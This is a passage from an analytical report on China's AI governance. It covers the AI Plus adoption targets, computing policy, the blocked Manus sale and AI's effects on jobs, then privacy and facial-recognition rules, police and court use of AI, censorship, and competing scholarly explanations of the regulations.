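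Coordination thus looks strongest where Beijing distributes research money, and weakest where provinces compete for investment or where one agency would have to take responsibility for a dangerous model. This roughly fits the 2023 prediction by Naughton and colleagues that the reorganisation would move bureaucratic conflicts elsewhere without ending them.

### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

The State Council put more emphasis in AI Plus than in 2017 on getting people and companies to use AI, which helps explain why it chose the economic planners to coordinate the work. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.

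| Deadline | Main goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90 per cent adoption; AI a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

The State Council didn't say whether officials should count people, companies or devices towards the adoption targets, or what makes a device "new generation". Officials could therefore reach the 70 per cent target by choosing a generous definition. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to the state security minister, Chen Yixin. That is over a third of the population, but it doesn't measure progress towards 70 per cent, because a person who has tried a chatbot may not own a new device or use an agent.

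The State Council wanted agencies to create demand for AI and make it cheaper and less risky to use. Its instructions cover shared centres for testing applications, public datasets, government purchasing and more tolerance of failed experiments. For example, a hospital might try a diagnostic tool at one of these centres before buying it.

The programme drew on years of local trials. Shanghai was combining AI with manufacturing and transport in a pilot zone in 2019, and Beijing proposed an "AI plus government affairs" platform in early 2020. Hope doubts that adoption will be quick, because local governments are short of money, venture capital is weak and companies have to change how they work. He cites a Zhejiang University professor who called existing projects "superficial".

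In the programme's section on governance, the State Council asked for more AI in public security warnings and management, in identifying and assessing online information, and in national security. The same section covers disaster rescue, city services, rural access to AI and pollution. Hope says that high-tech social governance in China generally means pervasive surveillance. That is a reasonable concern about the security clauses, but it applies much less to the sections on farming, medicine and scientific research. The planning commission has to coordinate all these areas, so its economic programme also serves the agencies that maintain social stability.

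AI Plus is part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's main economic plan up to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. The technology analyst Paul Triolo noted in the same collection that the planners want large computing clusters, national collections of training data and cheaper computing for small firms. They also want to "explore" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

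During the same legislative session, Zheng Shanjie said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, as Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reported. The State Council had set the same 2030 figure in 2017. The planning commission has kept the science ministry's old goal, and the problem of deciding which industries count as AI-related remains. Commission officials repeated their commitment to AI Plus in November 2026, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

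### Computing power and dependence on foreign chips

Training and running large models takes many advanced chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. The planning commission has tried to make fuller use of the chips China has. Its national computing network is meant to connect data centres and send work to those with spare capacity. A company in Shanghai could run a job in the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheaper, without waiting for a local data centre.

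Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, writes in DigiChina's collection that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could power them or anyone needed them. The new five-year plan gives the central government more control over where data centres are built. The planners also want companies to rent computing from large cloud providers. One state-backed think tank estimates the cloud usage rate of Chinese organisations at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Many state companies and agencies run their own small data centres, which compete for the same scarce chips.

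Schaefer argues that Beijing concentrates on reducing waste because it can do little more to speed up the development of better Chinese chips, which is now an engineering problem. Although the state can decide where a data centre goes, it can't order engineers to solve a manufacturing problem by a given date.

Beijing is still trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning commission, said in May 2026 that the commission was guiding companies to adapt Chinese models to Chinese chips, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). At the same briefing, she answered questions about AI, infrastructure and loans for new equipment, as Xu Weina (2026) reported in *NDRC: Advancing Major Project Construction*. The commission evidently treats AI as an investment programme as well as a technology.

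To use Chinese chips, a developer needs its engineers to rewrite its software, which may then run more slowly than on an American chip. In return, it gets a supplier that Washington can't cut off. Companies that expect tighter export controls may choose this themselves, while others may do it only because the government asks them to. For the second group, the pursuit of security works against the quick, cheap adoption that AI Plus is supposed to bring about.

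### The blocked sale of Manus

The conflict was sharper in the case of Manus, which makes a general-purpose AI agent. Its founders started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. In 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The planning commission houses this office and runs it with the commerce ministry.

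A policy brief, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, takes the decision as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. The joint opinions on agents appeared just over two weeks later, which fits that view. Officials may also have wanted to discourage other start-ups from moving abroad and selling themselves to foreign companies. One case can't show which reason mattered more, but both reasons put control over technology ahead of the founders' and investors' freedom to sell.

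Less than a year before, the State Council had promised in AI Plus to improve the ways investors can get their money out of AI companies, one of the most common being a sale to a large company. After Manus, anyone who invests in a promising Chinese agent company risks the government forbidding a foreign sale, even if the company has moved its headquarters. Hope counts China's weak venture capital among the main obstacles to AI Plus, and the decision probably made that problem a little worse. Beijing can make up for part of the loss with state money. Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase their loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent in 2026. But a start-up with no profits may be unable to repay a loan, so such companies usually sell shares instead.

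The Manus decision also strengthened the planning commission. Asia Society notes the commission's growing influence over cases in which AI companies restructure abroad. Because the commission also promotes AI companies, it has to weigh the economic goal against the security goal each time it helps decide who may buy one.

### Jobs and social stability

AI could also threaten social stability by putting people out of work. The police would deal with any protests, but the economic agencies are responsible for preventing the unemployment. In AI Plus, the State Council gave more detailed instructions on this than it had in 2017. It told officials to promote AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, support training, use AI to assess risks to employment, and direct innovation towards fields likely to create many jobs.

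These instructions set no targets and do not limit how many workers a company may replace, whereas the adoption goals in the same programme have numbers and deadlines. Officials who persuade factories to use more AI can therefore report progress towards the 70 per cent goal, but they have no comparable figure for jobs saved.

These aims can conflict in coal mining. In their *Implementation Opinions* on AI in energy, the planning commission and the National Energy Administration want AI to take over dangerous or labour-intensive work in mines. That would save lives, and it fits the State Council's preference for starting with high-risk jobs. But those jobs also support families and towns. Political scientist Jeremy Wallace, discussing China's slow move away from coal in DigiChina's collection, says laying off miners is politically hard even in a country without elections.

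The authorities have acted in individual disputes. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau published an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand until the company automated the job with AI. The company argued that this was a major enough change in circumstances to end the contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI. Such a ruling gives workers some protection against sudden dismissal, but it doesn't help people who can't get hired because software does the work.

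Some of the clearest public advice on AI and jobs has come from Li Meng, a retired official who presented the 2017 plan to the press as a vice-minister of science. At the March 2026 China Development Forum, organised by a State Council research centre, he called for "employment-friendly" AI that creates jobs as well as replacing workers, according to the China Development Research Foundation's bulletin. His speech shows that people close to policy were discussing AI's effect on jobs, but as a former vice-minister he could not commit the government to anything.

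The security agencies seem to worry about problems other than job losses, which remain a matter for the economic side of government. When Chen Yixin wrote about AI's effects on social governance in September 2026, he listed biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions and outdated laws. The summary of his article on the Chinese finance site JRJ does not mention unemployment.

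### Article 20 and the missing AI law

China's legislature has moved more slowly than its planners. In October 2025 its Standing Committee added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in its amended form on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision.

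Article 20 places no specific duty on companies, so it required nothing new in January of a chatbot developer that had complied with the CAC's rules in December 2025. It may still help regulators, whose rules need a legal basis, because the CAC can now cite a statute that mentions AI by name. The wording is so general that it could support many different rules.

China has promised a comprehensive AI law but has not passed one. In AI Plus, the State Council asked for progress on AI legislation, which it also included in its 2026 work plan. That plan also covers laws on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, so officials could write several narrow laws before a comprehensive one, or instead of it. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in the brief on agents, favours what Chinese lawyers call "small-incision" legislation, which deals with one typical risk at a time, because AI products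 change quickly.

Delaying a general AI law suits some agencies. The CAC can revise its own rules without asking the legislature, and a general law might divide its powers among other ministries. Companies might prefer one clear law to many overlapping rules, but any mistake in it would take longer to correct. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar in DigiChina's collection, describes the new five-year plan's "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete danger appears. She says China has treated generative AI in a similarly permissive way. That description is too simple for chatbots, which undergo CAC tests before release, but it fits the planning commission's wish to spread AI first and settle many of the legal questions later.

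### The state security minister's proposal

Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the CAC. He called for a system to prevent and control AI security risks, and said that existing laws, ethical principles and governance often lagged behind the technology. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, 2026) described the article as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI.

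Chen put political security first among six groups of risks. He also cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making software weaknesses much easier to find and exploit. A hacker who shut down a hospital or a power station would alarm any government, so this concern is separate from the Party's wish to control information.

In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen described innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline, and he did not call for a slowdown. He also wanted better "top-level design" of AI policy, but he was repeating Xi's instructions, so the phrase is poor evidence that he was criticising the planning commission. His proposal is not a rule. His ministry can investigate spies and help test models for cyber risks, but the planning commission and the CAC would have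 to agree to any system that covered the whole economy.

Such a system could restrict some of the products that AI Plus promotes. Chen singled out an open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster", which became very popular in China in the first half of 2026. He warned that outsiders could take remote control of users' devices through such tools and that sensitive data could leak. An agent needs access to a person's files and accounts to do much of its work, so stricter limits on access would make it safer but less useful. The planning commission is supposed to help raise adoption of agents and smart devices to 70 per cent by 2027.

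## Privacy and facial-recognition rules, and what they leave to the police, 2021 to 2026

Chen's list of AI risks in September 2026 included misuse of personal data, but China already had rules on who may film people or scan their faces. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, followed by a State Council regulation on public cameras in April 2025 and measures on facial recognition in June 2025. All three apply to both companies and the police. The main difference is in enforcement. A resident can take a company to a regulator or a court, but she mostly depends on the police and their superiors to correct the police.

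### A privacy law with its own section for the state

The legislature classed faces and other biometric data as sensitive, along with medical records and financial accounts. The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster (2021), requires a company to have a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards before it handles such data, and normally to get the person's separate consent. The company can't turn away a customer who refuses consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. In serious cases regulators can fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual revenue. Anyone harmed can also claim compensation, which the company must pay unless it proves it was not at fault.

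An organisation does not need consent when it handles data to carry out a legal duty, which covers most police work. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and collect no more data than they need. They must also tell people that they are handling their data, unless secrecy rules apply or doing so would interfere with their work. When these exceptions let the police follow a suspect without telling him, the law does not require them to tell him afterwards.

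Article 26 allows organisations to install cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and they must put up clear signs. They may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. A shop that uses its security camera for marketing without that consent breaks the rule, but a police force is much less likely to break it, because officials can describe almost any police use of a camera as public security work.

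If a state body violates the law, a superior body or a data regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face discipline. The law sets no fine for the state body. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, call this model "asymmetric". In their reading, state bodies face only administrative liability, while companies also face civil claims. The article on compensation does not exclude state bodies by name, so a lawyer might challenge that reading.

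Lee and Zhou cite a 2022 case from Henan province, where officials altered people's COVID health codes to stop them from withdrawing money from banks caught up in a fraud. The authorities punished the officials under Party and civil-service discipline rules, but only after a public outcry.

### The 2025 rules on cameras and face scans

| Rule | Main duties | Room for the police | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
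| Personal Information Protection Law | Separate consent for face data; public cameras only for public security | No consent needed for legal duties; no notice if it would impede them | Fines and lawsuits for companies; correction and discipline for state bodies |
| Video regulation | Only local governments and responsible operators may install public cameras; none in bedrooms, toilets or changing rooms | State bodies may view footage for investigations and emergencies | Police can fine organisations up to 20,000 yuan and individuals up to 10,000; superiors discipline the police |
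| Facial-recognition measures | Offer another way to prove identity; never pressure people into a scan | Scanners allowed in public places for public security; other laws override several duties | The CAC and police inspect; penalties come from other laws |

The video regulation outranks the facial-recognition measures because the State Council issued it, while the CAC and the police ministry wrote the measures. *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the Chinese text with an English translation. Local governments build the systems on main roads and squares, while the operators of shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations build their own. Each operator must register its system with the police and keep a log of who views the footage and why.

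The State Council requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose, but sets no fixed maximum. This favors investigators who need video from the previous month over the people recorded in it.

Article 20 lets state bodies view or obtain footage to investigate cases and deal with emergencies. They must follow the procedures in other laws and obtain no more than they need, but the article doesn't require a judge or any other outsider to approve the request. Under Article 25 the police supervise their own staff. Anyone may report an officer for abuse, and a superior body then decides what to do.

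The facial-recognition measures, translated in full in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), are stricter on everyday scanning. A company can't make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would do the same job. It must normally keep face data on the scanning device and not send it over the internet. Once it has stored 100,000 people's faces, it must file details with the provincial internet regulator or a higher office.

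The measures don't apply to research or to training algorithms. CSET calls this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" of facial recognition for those purposes. That description is probably too strong, since the privacy law has no such exemption and a developer would still need consent or another legal basis. Still, the exemption frees developers of face-matching software, including those that supply the police, from the new filing and storage rules. When the CAC revised its 2023 draft, it wanted to avoid excessive restraints on the technology, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025).

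### A gate, a shop and a street

If a housing estate requires a face scan at the gate, the facial-recognition measures require its manager to offer residents another convenient way in, such as a key card. Residents can withdraw any consent they gave and have their data deleted. If the manager refuses, they can go to court or complain to the data regulators, who must tell them the outcome. The Supreme People's Court had already told judges in 2021 that property managers need residents' consent for such scans.

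Residents who use a key card can still be filmed by an ordinary camera above the gate, and the police may have access to that camera. In 2019, a Party-owned newspaper reported that more than 3,400 residential communities in Shanghai had smart security equipment connected to the police's "Public Security Brain". The example comes from *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank.

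A shopping centre may film customers to prevent theft if it puts up a sign. If a shop there also uses facial recognition to follow customers from shelf to shelf and guess what they will buy, it needs their separate consent under the privacy law. The 2025 measures go further and allow face scanners in public places only where public security requires them. Customers can ask what data the shop holds, have it deleted, complain or sue, and prosecutors or consumer organisations can sue if the shop has harmed many customers. The main difficulty for customers is finding out whether a shop is using facial recognition on them, because a camera for catching thieves looks the same as one for studying shoppers.

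The video regulation and the privacy law's section on state bodies govern police cameras on the street. The police need a public security purpose and a sign, but they don't need a passer-by's consent or have to offer her another route. If someone steals her bicycle, she can ask to see the relevant footage, though the operator has to agree. The regulation gives her no right to see the log of who has viewed footage of her. If she suspects that an officer is tracking her, she can report him, but only the police hold the evidence she would need to convince his superiors.

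### The wildlife park and the subway

Guo Bing, a law professor, challenged the use of facial recognition in court before the 2025 rules. He held an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park and sued in 2019 after the park changed its entry system to facial recognition. Lee and Zhou describe the case as China's first over the commercial use of the technology. In November 2020 a district court ruled that the park had broken its contract by changing the terms of entry on its own. The court found no violation of data protection, because Guo had agreed to have his photograph taken when he bought the pass.

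In April 2021 a higher court in Hangzhou went further, holding the park liable for using Guo's facial data in its recognition system without his consent. The judges considered facial data more sensitive than most personal information, so agreeing to a photograph did not count as consent to a face scan. The court did not accept Guo's argument that the park's use of the technology was illegal in itself. The state broadcaster and the Supreme People's Court later presented the judgment as one of the ten most important cases of 2021.

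In 2019 Beijing's rail control centre announced a state project to use facial recognition to sort subway passengers for security checks. Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University argued that the centre had no authority to decide this without a public hearing, and that it was treating every passenger as a potential criminal. The centre delayed the system for nearly two years, then introduced it at several stations as a voluntary express lane for passengers who registered their names and faces. The social network Weibo later suspended Lao's account.

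Lee and Zhou contrast Guo's success with Lao's failure, but Lao partly succeeded. She argued in public, not in court, and the centre delayed its plan and made it voluntary. Guo's judgment gave later customers a precedent to cite, whereas the concession Lao won depended on the goodwill of the agency she had criticised.

### The official case and public opinion

The government presents the new rules as protection for citizens. China's State Council said the video regulation it published in February 2025 would "better protect personal privacy while safeguarding public security". A CAC official made a similar case for the facial-recognition measures, citing significant public attention (Wang, 2025, *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*).

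China bans the production of small cameras for eavesdropping, but a 2024 media investigation found them on sale on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, according to Sixth Tone. Cameras are also banned in hotel rooms. If a guest finds one, the police can confiscate the equipment, delete the recordings and fine whoever installed it.

Officials also argue that cameras prevent crime and help catch criminals. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that a Hangzhou system recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, reports that the cameras have also improved road safety and the response to fires and floods. One quick arrest is good evidence that a system can work, but not that cameras reduce crime. To show that, researchers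 would need to compare crime in similar places with and without the cameras, using reliable police figures.

Public support is also hard to establish. Lee and Zhou cite commentators who find that many Chinese people favour facial recognition because it makes them feel safer or saves time. They also cite a 2021 newspaper report on a survey that found people increasingly alarmed by its spread to everyday places such as public toilets. Both can be true, because the same person may welcome cameras on a dark street but resent having to scan their face to get toilet paper.

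Direct survey questions probably overstate support for police cameras in China, because people who know that a critic lost her Weibo account have a reason to tell a stranger that they approve. Censorship also affects sincere answers, since someone who has never read about the detentions in Xinjiang judges the technology by its use against thieves. Complaining about shops and housing estates is less risky, so surveys probably measure opinions of companies more reliably than opinions of the police.

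### What the police use and what they have only ordered

Minister of Public Security Wang Xiaohong told police forces in 2024 to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing, which tries to prevent crimes or unrest. Olcott examined 12 tenders from police and local authorities, with budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour. Police in Datong wanted cameras that could identify a person's gender, posture and clothing.

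These sums are small compared with the 300 billion yuan that analysts think the authorities spent on the first generation of cameras in the mid-2010s. New AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have paid their suppliers late or not at all. Some governments now keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that process the video. Like the earlier police contracts, these tenders don't show whether the systems work.

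The new systems let an officer type a description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat", and retrieve matching footage. Industry executives told Olcott that police in Hangzhou already used the upgraded technology and that it saved them a lot of time. Their account is fair evidence that police use the technology, though suppliers have an interest in praising its results.

The facial-recognition measures don't cover searches by clothing, because the CAC defined facial recognition as using facial information to distinguish a person's identity. The video regulation covers collecting, sending, displaying and storing footage but has no article on software that analyses it. The privacy law's general limits still apply once the police can identify the person, but regulators have written more detailed rules for a face scanner at a housing estate than for software that searches a whole city's cameras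 by clothing.

Some uses against protesters are better documented than the predictive systems. Ryan and colleagues recount that after the 2022 "White Paper" protests against COVID lockdowns, the authorities tracked down and visited even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police. Officers warned them not to protest again.

The same report describes the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, which gathers data on everything from emergency calls to rubbish disposal. According to a 2019 media report, over 8,000 of its video channels were shared with the police. In a 2023 procurement document, one town in the district asked for software to find illegally parked cars and to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The town did not specify what kind of crowd, so the software could help prevent a crush or break up a demonstration.

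Many police forces announced in 2025 that they were adopting large language models from DeepSeek. The police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, described a platform that analyses suspects' movements and vehicles. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) says that most such projects were still pilots that October, and that officers mainly used the models for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Cheung and Lau cite Pei's 2024 book for this, but it came out before the police could have adopted DeepSeek's R1, so the claim is best taken as an informed judgement. Ryan and colleagues also think generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage.

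The boldest claims come from trade fairs. At a Beijing exhibition in June 2026, companies advertised cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation" (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). At another fair, in Lianyungang that September, Tay saw AI lie detection and a robot dog that fires a net at someone holding a knife (2026, *How to catch a baddie*). Companies at these fairs want police contracts, and reporters at an earlier police technology conference found it hard to tell how many of the systems on show worked (The New York Times, *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*).

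The push for AI may also create new weaknesses for the security services, Mei (2026) warns in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American think tank RAND. For example, police who trust an inaccurate alert can pursue the wrong person while missing a real threat.

### Prosecutors and courts

AI is more established in the courts than in predictive policing. Shanghai launched its "206 System" in 2019 to connect the files of police, prosecutors and judges. The software, built by iFlytek, checks evidence and advises on whether a suspect should be arrested or released on bail. Two academics with inside access and data from 2018 to 2021 found that the system used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

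A poor suspect could therefore look more dangerous than a rich one accused of the same crime. Ryan and colleagues also expect the system to increase bias against Uyghurs and other minorities, because it was trained on past cases. This fear is reasonable, but the report has no data on the system's recommendations by ethnic group. They did find that prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation, not the data, the model or its accuracy, so a defence lawyer would have trouble showing that the recommendation was wrong.

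Newer software can put pressure on prosecutors. If Shanghai's case-handling model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form, which is more work than accepting the recommendation. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist and never decide a case. The privacy law lets people refuse important decisions made solely by automated means, but that right doesn't help a defendant when an official signs the decision, even if the official simply followed the software.

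In 2024 Shenzhen introduced a system that covers 85 steps of a trial, from filing the case to drafting the judgment. After the judge decides the outcome and confirms the key facts, the software helps write the judgment. It began with civil and commercial cases, and the court plans to extend it to all cases but has not yet done so. Anhui province reported that its own system had cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70 per cent. Faster review could shorten a suspect's time in detention, but we can't tell from Anhui's figure whether the prosecutors made more mistakes.

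### Automated censorship and its human reviewers

Censorship on social networks and video sites works on a larger scale than the filters inside chatbots. Companies use software to scan posts, images and live streams, delete obvious violations and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. The software can also push a post down the rankings without deleting it, so the writer may not realise that hardly anyone has seen it. Tencent and Baidu sell these tools to smaller companies that must censor their users but can't afford to develop their own.

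Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now performs much of this work. Their evidence on the software comes largely from the companies' descriptions, which don't show how often the software removes harmless posts. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report. Ryan and colleagues make broad claims about Chinese repression, but the Chinese documents they cite generally support their account of the systems' purpose.

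Their evidence on the reviewers is more direct and comes from 100 job advertisements from 2025. These showed that employers still wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise satire, coded language and subjects that might soon become sensitive. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, below the average wage in big cities. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes to engineers, who use the corrections to improve it.

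The software is weakest in minority languages, which offer companies little profit. Some employers advertised for reviewers who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. The state is paying for language models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of them.

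## Scholars' explanations of the rules: control, growth, legitimacy and bureaucracy

China's rules on cameras and face scans protect people from companies much better than from the police. One explanation is that the Party regulates AI mainly to stay in power, by watching people and limiting what they can read. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu (2025) describe this control thesis as the dominant view outside China and reject it. Other scholars give more weight to economic growth, public pressure or rivalry between ministries.

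### Growth, stability and ideology

In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (2020), Jinghan Zeng asks whether AI will help the Party keep power. He starts from the Party's legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of its right to rule. In his view, legitimacy depends on economic growth, social stability and ideology, and growth has mattered most since the early 1980s.

AI could create new industries as the economy slows and give the police better tools. In the distant future, computers might even plan an economy efficiently, which Soviet planners never managed. Richard Liu, the founder of JD.com, said in 2017 that robots would make communism possible within his generation. Zeng considers this prospect very remote but thinks such talk already helps the Party's propaganda.

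AI could also weaken the Party. Zeng cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 100 million Chinese workers might need new occupations by 2030. Gao Qiqi, who later joined the science ministry's expert committee, warned in 2017 that unemployed professionals would be harder to placate than factory workers. Zeng concludes that surveillance alone can't secure the regime if its leaders handle these changes badly.

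He also doubts that the state acts as a single body. Government departments and other public bodies installed cameras separately and used different video standards, so one street might have dozens of cameras whose footage nobody could easily combine. Cities turned to AI partly to connect these cameras.

Zeng's theory implies that officials will promote AI energetically, soften rules that threaten growth and step in when the technology causes unrest. Zeng published a year before the first binding AI rules and was explaining why the state promotes the technology, so using his theory to explain the rules extends it beyond his original question.

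### Content control and the people who reshape it

Sheehan traces individual clauses of the rules back to their origins. He ranks information control first among the motives, then AI's effects on society, then China's wish to lead in the technology. He considers the prestige of regulating AI early only a small bonus. If prestige had been a main aim, he argues, China would probably not have started with recommendation algorithms, which played little part in the international debate.

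He describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers:

1. A new product or event creates a problem.
2. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities shape how officials understand it.
3. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about remedies.
4. Ministries bargain over the text.

Proposals can move back and forth between these layers. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi directed the early AI rules in detail. State media did not credit him with these rules, although they often credit him with policies in other fields. The rules also lack the uncompromising approach of policies he did direct, such as the COVID lockdowns.

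If Sheehan is right, regulators will defend the controls on content, while outsiders will change much of the rest of the rules. Outsiders will also have less influence on politically sensitive subjects, where the Party narrows the debate.

### Leniency as industrial policy

The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks foreign observers overestimate how strict the rules are. She agrees that the government acted early mainly because it feared losing control over public debate. Outside that area, in her view, the government has little wish to regulate AI companies strictly, because it invests in them, gives them data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports reduced that wish further.

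Zhang draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams, who argued that laws can change behaviour by signalling what is expected, even without penalties. Such signals matter especially in China, where agencies and courts watch for signs of what the leaders want. In July 2023 investors were nervous. A crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value, and youth unemployment was above 20 per cent. By making the final generative AI measures milder than the draft, the government signalled to investors, regulators and judges that it wanted the industry to grow. The signal was credible because seven agencies had agreed on the text.

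Zhang's theory predicts that Chinese officials will control information strictly but regulate other areas lightly until a danger becomes obvious. They may then act suddenly and harshly, as they did against the big internet platforms in late 2020 after tolerating them for years. She worries that with AI they could notice the danger too late.

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* supports the division she draws, finding that companies have lighter duties before release for risks other than forbidden information. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) rates China's requirements as perhaps more onerous on paper than those of the EU and the United States. In practice, it reports, officials expect full compliance from giants such as Baidu and Tencent but informally give smaller firms more freedom.

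That freedom now looks more limited than it did in 2024. The companies that the CAC penalised in September 2026 were not national champions. But the reports mentioned no fines, so the punishments still fit Zhang's account of leniency towards companies.

### Company responsibility and the official balance

Other legal scholars have focused on who must carry out the rules. Dong and Chen (2024), in *Meta-Regulation*, describe China's approach to regulating generative AI as "primary responsibility". Chen and Xu summarize this as a focus on constraining the companies that provide the service. This suits the state because officials can't check millions of conversations that the companies already handle.

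Dong and Chen's title presents meta-regulation as a better alternative to primary responsibility. Meta-regulation generally means that a regulator supervises how companies regulate themselves. Companies do most of the work under either system, but meta-regulation gives them more freedom to design their own checks. China's 2025 standard for chatbots, with its question banks and pass marks, leaves them rather little of that freedom. The idea of primary responsibility predicts that duties will fall on the provider whatever a rule's purpose, but it explains less about why the state wants the rule.

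Chinese scholars often describe the task of AI regulation as balancing development and security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the resulting policy "prudent but accommodative". Premier Li Keqiang said in 2018 that the government wanted to avoid "imposing a regulatory straitjacket right away" on new industries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show how this works for self-driving cars and financial AI in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. Officials allow local trials under conditions on data and public safety, then turn the results into national standards.

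The state newspaper China Daily gave a similar explanation for the generative AI measures in 2026, writing that regulators had focused on the content of services and left room to develop the models. This is only partly true, because the measures and the 2025 standard also restrict training data.

The idea that China's rules balance control and growth predicts local trials and frequent revisions, and China has had plenty of both. It doesn't predict whether a revision will tighten or loosen the rules. When the final measures appeared in 2023, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan wrote that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity. If slow growth is a security problem, officials can call almost any choice a balance. A comprehensive law might force them to rank the two aims more clearly, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft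 is available.

### State, society and market

Chen and Xu attack the control thesis most directly, accusing its supporters of confirmation bias. They say that if a Chinese policy helps the economy, supporters answer that growth keeps the Party in power, and if it pleases the public, they answer that contented people don't rebel. No evidence could then count against the thesis. This is a fair objection to the loosest version of the thesis, but a scholar can avoid it by saying in advance what control would not explain.

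One of their two case studies is about protecting children. China began limiting the time minors spent on online games in 2005 and later extended the idea to video apps and chatbots. In 2021 ByteDance put verified users under 14 of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, into a youth mode that limited them to 40 minutes a day and locked them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The generative AI measures require providers to prevent minors from becoming addicted. The April 2023 draft had applied this duty to users of all ages.

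Chen and Xu argue that the limits on how long children can use chatbots exist because many parents wanted them. A child who spends too long with a chatbot does not threaten the Party. The system checks ages using China's national identity numbers, which the state may have introduced for political reasons, but this use of them has little to do with control.

Their other case is online content. They point out that foreign studies focus on political censorship and pornography and largely ignore the rules against "undesirable" material, such as gore, vulgar pranks and misleading headlines. They also describe a blogger who claimed in February 2024 that she had been given a Chinese pupil's lost homework in Paris. Journalists and internet users looked for the pupil and found that the blogger had invented the story. The police penalised her for spreading rumours, and the big platforms permanently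 closed accounts that had earned an estimated 20 million to 100 million yuan a year.

Chen and Xu attribute the severity of the response to public dislike of falsehood and to advertisers who avoid dishonest partners. This explains the platforms' decision better than it explains the police penalty. Officials can stretch the offence to cover unwelcome news, so they have a reason to keep using it.

Chen and Xu's theory predicts that public demand and commercial interests will shape the rules along with the state's own aims. The 2026 measures on companion chatbots, which came after their article, fit this prediction well. According to a University of Cologne blog post, regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. But Chen and Xu acknowledge that politically sensitive subjects need separate study. Their cases are good evidence that control is not the only explanation for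 the rules, but don't show how large a part it plays.

### Using AI for surveillance and making rules for surveillance

Whether the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance is a separate question from whether its desire for surveillance explains its AI rules. Writers often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

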